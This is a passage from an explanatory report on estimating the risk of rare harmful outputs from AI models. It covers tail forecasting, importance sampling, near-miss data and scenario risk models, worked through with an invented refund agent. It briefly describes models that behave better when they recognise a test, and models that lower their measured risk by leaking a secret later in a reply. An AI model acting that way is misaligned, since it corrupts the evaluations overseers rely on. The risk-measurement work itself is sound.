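2. They convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and take the ten highest. If $S$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$, extreme value theory suggests that $\ln S$ is close to a straight line, $a\psi + b$, among the highest scores. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten scores.
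3. They extend the line to the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in use. This score is $-(\ln n + b)/a$, and converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the worst of the $n$ queries.

The next table uses invented figures to apply the method to the refund agent. The unwanted response is to approve a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The line goes through two points instead of ten to keep the arithmetic simple.

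| Number of messages | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1% | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | −0.83 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in messages adds 0.69 to the score. The agent made no mistakes in the test, but the forecast gives the worst message of the year a 10% chance of getting a false refund. The small chances from other messages raise the probability of at least one false refund to about 36%.

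Small differences in the test results can greatly change the forecast. If the worst of 100 messages had a probability of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 100 million, the line would rise more slowly, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 would fall from 10% to 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests to Claude models for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

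The average error was much larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. The average error in that test was a factor of about 1.5.

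They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response in up to 500,000 queries. That is very few queries for a popular chatbot but a lot for one retailer's agent. The retailer would still need to know how likely a false refund is to become a million-dollar loss.

### Measuring very small probabilities

If a model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 replies, a tester would need tens of thousands of replies to estimate that rate by counting. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) looked for methods that need fewer runs, using very small models with one, two or four layers. It studied single-word outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about four billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then limited each method to 65,536 runs.

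Importance sampling worked best. It oversamples inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose a tester uses a certain kind of input 1,000 times as often as it occurs naturally and gets the output in 5 of 100 runs. Each of the five counts as a thousandth of an occurrence, so the estimate is 0.005%. Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity and extending its tail, which was less accurate but still better than ordinary sampling.

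Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare output as zero if the search finds no input that produces it. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) developed a method that fails this way less often. It approaches the rare output in stages and multiplies the probabilities of passing from one stage to the next. They found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. When they penalised underestimates heavily, an older method could score best because it tended to overestimate. This would suit an audit for catastrophic failures, but a retailer that budgeted from the inflated estimate would spend too much.

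*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to whole replies from larger models. The researchers altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general set of methods for finding rare behaviour and estimating its probability.

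Angell and colleagues also show how much a single test can miss. When they took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Harmless-looking changes in wording also affected the risk, and one raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from 5 in a trillion to 0.15%.

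They then used some reworded requests to predict the worst-case risk among others, with good results. But they split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests at random, so nearly all of the original requests must have had rewordings in both groups. The test shows that the method can handle new wordings, but not whether it can handle new kinds of request. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which the retailer probably doesn't have, and relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful.

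### When the tests lack a dangerous kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if they do, a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of query. Suppose one customer message in 10,000 uses a particular trick. A test of 1,000 messages has a 90% chance of containing no such message, while a year's 100,000 messages would contain about ten. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary messages, and the line fitted to them would be far too low to predict the trick's scores.

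In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word, using real user prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen because its error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60.

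A fixed safety margin wouldn't solve the problem, because forecasts can also be too high. In a separate analysis of five measures from the same collection of chats, including reply length, the average forecast was too high for four. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous queries. So a retailer can't rely on its test messages just because they resemble last month's customer messages on average.

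One proposal is to train the model itself so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. However, a model trained this way may lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by leaking a secret later in its reply, beyond the part being measured.

A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it will get risk scores that are too low, however closely the test queries resemble real ones. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) expect laboratory observations in general to give little certainty about how AI systems behave outside the lab.

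### Near misses as substitute outcomes

A near miss is a failure that could have become a severe event but didn't. For example, the refund agent might approve $50,000 in false claims before an employee happens to check the account. If the 10,000 deployments had 120 recorded near misses and 20 severe events in one year, evaluators would have 140 outcomes, more than the 100 recommended for a validation study.

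Near misses are useful for this purpose only if the checklist items that predict them also predict severe events. Each feature in the next table splits the 10,000 deployments into two groups of 5,000.

| Feature | Near misses with it | Near misses without it | Severe events with it | Severe events without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can write to the agent | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| An alarm reports unusual payouts | 90 | 30 | 4 | 16 |

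A score fitted to near misses would give outside access and an alarm the same number of risk points, because deployments with either feature have three times as many near misses. This would be right for outside access, which also goes with three times as many severe events. But deployments with an alarm have only a quarter as many severe events as those without one, so the score would penalise a safeguard that works.

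This can happen even if the agents in both groups make the same number of mistakes. Suppose 100 dangerous errors begin in each group. With the alarm, staff catch and record 90, four become severe, and six end unnoticed. Without it, staff catch and record 30, 16 become severe, and 54 end unnoticed. The alarm prevents some severe events and makes near misses more visible.

Evaluators could avoid the second effect by searching every deployment's logs for the same thing, such as refunds without a matching order, whether or not anyone noticed at the time. They would then count 100 errors in each group. The alarm would add no risk points, though the score still wouldn't reflect any severe events it prevents. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could also track the highest elicitation probability during use, which doesn't depend on what staff notice, as a sign of how close the model is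 to failing.

Near misses can also mislead when their causes differ from those of severe events. Most of the agent's small losses might come from misunderstood complaints, and the million-dollar losses from organised fraud. A checklist item about how well the agent understands complaints would then predict only the small losses. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about test queries, that a better forecasting method won't help if the scores on common inputs contain little information about rare ones.

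Even 20 severe events can reveal a large reversal like the one for the alarm. If the alarm had no effect, a 16 to 4 split or a more uneven one would occur only about 1% of the time. With five severe events, a 4 to 1 split or a more uneven one would occur 38% of the time, so builders would have to rely on judgement.

### Multiplying the steps to a severe event

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as building scenarios that lead from a hazard to harm, then estimating how likely and how harmful each one is. They argue that a score on a capability test is an input to a risk model, not a measure of risk. A test that shows an AI model can help with hacking can't show how many criminals will use it or whom they will attack.

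SaferAI, a research organisation, set out its approach in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), the approach combines estimates from experts with estimates from language models playing experts. The human experts take part in a Delphi study, answering over several rounds with anonymous feedback in between. A computer then draws a value for each step of the scenario from the range of estimates, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to show the uncertainty in the result.

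*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to hacking. It first models the risk without AI, then uses AI models' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much AI changes each part of the scenario. It connects the parts with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which factors depend on which.

A scenario for the refund agent could have three steps. All the figures are invented, and each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

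| Step within a year | Middle estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a phrase that gets false refunds | 10% | 2% to 50% | Test queries and the agent's logs |
| The phrase spreads before the retailer notices | 20% | 10% to 40% | Fraud at other retailers, expert judgement |
| Losses reach $1 million before anyone stops the agent | 10% | 2% to 50% | Emergency drills, records of staff response times |

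Multiplying the middle estimates gives 0.2%. Multiplying the three low ends gives 0.004% and the three high ends 10%, but all three estimates are unlikely to be so wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range extends from the middle estimate by a factor of

$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 5)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 5)^2} \approx 10.8$$

in each direction. The factors 5, 2 and 5 come from the ranges in the table.

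| Errors in the three estimates | Middle result | 90% range | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2% | 0.02% to 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Always in the same direction | 0.2% | 0.004% to 10% | 2.2% |

The average is above the middle result because a few simulations give very high probabilities. The retailer should use the average to calculate expected costs. A $10,000 precaution that always prevented the million-dollar loss would cost too much if the experts' errors were independent, because the expected loss would be about $5,400. It would be worth buying if the errors all went in the same direction, because the expected loss would be about $22,000. Both calculations use the same estimates and ranges for the three steps.

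The steps may also depend on one another. Suppose the experts gave 20% and 10% as the overall frequencies of the last two steps, but losses become uncontrolled only when the phrase spreads over a holiday weekend with nobody on duty. Every uncontrolled loss then follows a phrase that spread, so the last two steps together have a probability of 10% instead of 2%, and the result is 1% instead of 0.2%. Touzet and colleagues write that published estimates tend to overlook such dependencies.

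*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses bands instead of precise probabilities. It adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can often combine the known failure rates of separate parts. Modern AI systems don't divide into parts this way, so assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and opportunities to act, and trace how each could lead to harm. They place each risk in a likelihood band and a severity band, each of which might span one order of magnitude, and record their assumptions. The refund scenario's middle result would fall in a band from 0.1% to 1%, but the scenario's 90% range extends well beyond both ends.

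#### Which estimates can be checked

The retailer can check parts of its scenario directly by searching for phrases that trick the agent and holding a drill to see how quickly staff stop the payouts. It is harder to test whether criminals would share a phrase widely, so that estimate depends more on expert judgement.

The mix of data and judgement varies by field. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* contrasts hacking, where experts have decades of records about flaws and breaches, with biological weapons, where they must mostly reason about attacks that have never happened. Language models can provide more estimates cheaply, but those estimates add no new observations. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated only moderately with people's.

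By the rule of three, about 140 deployment-years of similar agents running without a severe event would cast doubt on the 2.2% at the top of the range. The result covers only this scenario, and the retailer can't estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that nobody thought to model.

### Supplying items and starting probabilities

Checklist builders could replace questions that invite a guess with ones that assessors can answer from test results. For example, they could replace "Does the agent resist manipulation?" with "What is the forecast probability of a false refund at the expected yearly volume?" Two assessors would agree more often if they used the same test messages. Near misses are a good source of new questions, but the weights of those questions should remain provisional until builders can compare them with severe events.

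Scenario models can help estimate how many points a safeguard should be worth. Suppose an emergency stop lowers the probability of a scenario's last step from 10% to 2%. The scenario becomes five times less likely, which is worth about four points if each point multiplies the odds by 1.5. But if the scenario accounts for only half of the agent's total risk, the stop lowers the total by 40%, which is worth about one point.

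Builders could also use the scenario's result as a starting probability for agents of this type, but it should count for little once data on real outcomes are available. If the errors are independent, the top of the result's 90% range is about 120 times the bottom. For a rate based on a single observed event, that ratio is about 90, so the scenario model provides about as much information as one severe event.

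The first two steps should be much easier to test than the whole scenario, because they happen more often. If the middle estimates applied to all 10,000 deployments, then in a year people would find a working phrase in 1,000 of them, the phrase would spread in 200, and it would cause a severe loss in 20. Evaluators could check the first estimate within months by searching the logs for working phrases.
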